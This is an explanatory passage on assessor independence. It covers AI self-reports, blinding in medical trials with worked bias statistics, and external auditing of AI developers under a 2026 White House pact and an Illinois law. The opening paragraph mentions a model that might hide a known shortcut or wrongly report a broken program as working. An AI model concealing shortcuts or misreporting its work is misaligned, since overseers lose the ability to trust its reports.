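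Separate rewards can remove a reason to hide a known shortcut, but they don't make the model an independent assessor. It still has the same evidence and blind spots it had while working. If it mistakes a broken program for a working one, it can honestly report success, and the second reward gives it no new way to find the error.

### Assessors who don't know which result is wanted

The Gujarat reform gave auditors less reason to please the factories. Medical researchers often instead keep the assessor from knowing which verdict would please anyone. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive a new treatment and which an older one or a placebo. An assessor is *blinded* if he doesn't know which patients got which. He may still misjudge a patient, but he can't deliberately or unconsciously favour the new treatment.

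Blinding a surgeon is difficult, because the surgeon has to perform the operation, but it is sometimes possible. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes a trial in which the surgeon inserted a catheter and a technician then either delivered radio-frequency energy through it or did not. In other trials, the manufacturer supplied devices for placing an implant in the palate, some of which were empty. Blinding whoever examines the patients afterwards is usually much easier.

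The best way to test the effect of blinding is to have a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied trials that did this. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* reports their finding that unblinded assessors were too optimistic about patients who received the treatment.

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on bias in trials, reports a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64 for outcomes that depend on judgement and have two possible results, such as better or not better. A ratio of 1 would mean that blinding made no difference, and a lower ratio means that the treatment looked better to unblinded assessors.

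Suppose that 50 of 100 untreated patients are still ill at the end of a trial, and a blinded assessor finds 40 of 100 treated patients still ill. The odds of illness in the treated group are 40 to 60, or 0.67. With an unblinded assessor, those odds would be multiplied by 0.64, giving 0.43, which corresponds to 30 ill patients. The treatment would appear to have cured 20 people instead of 10. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.64 estimate is 0.43 to 0.96, which would put the apparent number of cures anywhere from 11 to 28.

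For outcomes on a scale, such as the severity of a symptom, the review gives an exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations. The exaggeration seems to be larger when patients report their own symptoms. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* puts it at 0.56 standard deviations when these patients know which treatment they received. Some of that may be real improvement, however, since a patient who expects to feel better may actually feel better.

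### Why large comparisons find no average effect

Most research on blinding compares trials that had blinded assessors with trials that didn't, and the effect often disappears. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four studies that had pooled outcomes of all kinds and found a ratio of 1.01 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for the side effects of medicines.

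These results can be true even if unblinded assessors are biased. Many trials measure outcomes that leave little room for judgement, such as death. The review also counted trials as unblinded if their reports did not make the blinding clear, and some of those must have had blinded assessors. Suppose the true ratio is 0.64 for outcomes that depend on judgement and 1 for all others. If a quarter of the trials measured the first kind, and half of the trials counted as unblinded were really blinded, the average ratio would be 0.64 to the power of one-eighth, or about 0.95, which is well within the review's confidence interval.

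Trials also differ in their patients, treatments and quality, which can hide an effect of blinding or create a false one. Having a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients avoids this problem. *The impact of blinding on trial results* reviewed both types of evidence and concluded from comparisons within trials that unblinded assessors "probably" lead to exaggerated benefits. It concluded only that they "may" from comparisons between trials, which covered more than 1,500 trials for each type of outcome. One weakness of comparisons within trials is that researchers may be more likely to use two assessors when they expect judgement to matter.

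Dilution cannot explain all of the results for side effects, because the ratio was 1.01 even for side effects that depend on judgement. But the same study found that trials reported less harm when patients or their doctors knew the treatment, with ratios of about 0.65, possibly because the assessor depends on what they tell him. If a patient does not mention feeling sick, or a doctor does not write it down, a blinded assessor will miss it as easily as an unblinded one. An unbiased assessor may therefore pass on the bias of a patient or doctor.

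### Outside auditors for AI developers

AI developers mostly assess their own models. They choose which dangers to test for, run many of the tests, decide what result would count as too dangerous, and publish a report. An outside auditor would be hard to blind, because it needs to work closely with the company and will know what result the company wants. The auditor's independence therefore depends largely on the terms of its appointment.

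In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Donald Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

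The agreement had no deadlines until December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) points out that no deadline applies to the audits themselves.

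Each company chooses its own auditor, and can do so a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor might apply. The published list of commitments does not cover who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see or who checks its work. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. That board could check the auditors' work, but he did not say who would sit on it.

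An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models.

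Under an earlier text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor, but the fee must not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published in part. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the same right of access in the final law.

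| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | White House commitments | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | Factory | Researchers, at random | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays | Factory | Central fund | Not specified | Developer, whatever the result |
| What the auditor can examine | Waste water and chimney gas | Waste water and chimney gas | Not specified | All reasonably necessary materials |
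| Who repeats the auditor's work | Nobody | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Not specified | Nobody |

The Illinois ban on paying auditors based on their findings prevents the crudest form of pressure. But a developer can still hire someone more lenient the next year, and the text does not limit how long it can keep an auditor it likes. Gujarat's old rules set a three-year limit, and they still failed.

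Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, an Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and their methods. This publicity could make a difference, because approving a company shortly before a disaster could damage an auditor's reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can improve auditing in markets with only a few large audit firms, but they think the recent history of American finance shows that reputation is not enough without oversight.

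The state can also punish developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The earlier text forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. The state therefore has to distinguish honest errors from deception, which is difficult.

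A greater limitation is that the developer sets some of the standards it is audited against. In Gujarat, the government set the pollution limit and auditors measured the pollution. In Illinois, the developer writes its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has complied with the law, which includes following its own plan. The audit section doesn't require the auditor to test a model. A developer with a lax threshold could therefore pass the audit. However, its plan must explain how it uses outsiders to assess the risks, and its reports on new models must disclose how far they were involved.

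Regulators could apply parts of the Gujarat reform to AI by assigning auditors from an approved list, collecting the fees centrally and having a second team repeat a random sample of the first team's tests. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they surely would with AI developers. The second team would need to know what the first one saw. The earlier Illinois text lets developers restrict note-taking and forbid auditors to copy or remove materials. Those limits protect trade secrets and security, but they could leave a later reviewer with the auditor's conclusions and little of the evidence behind them.
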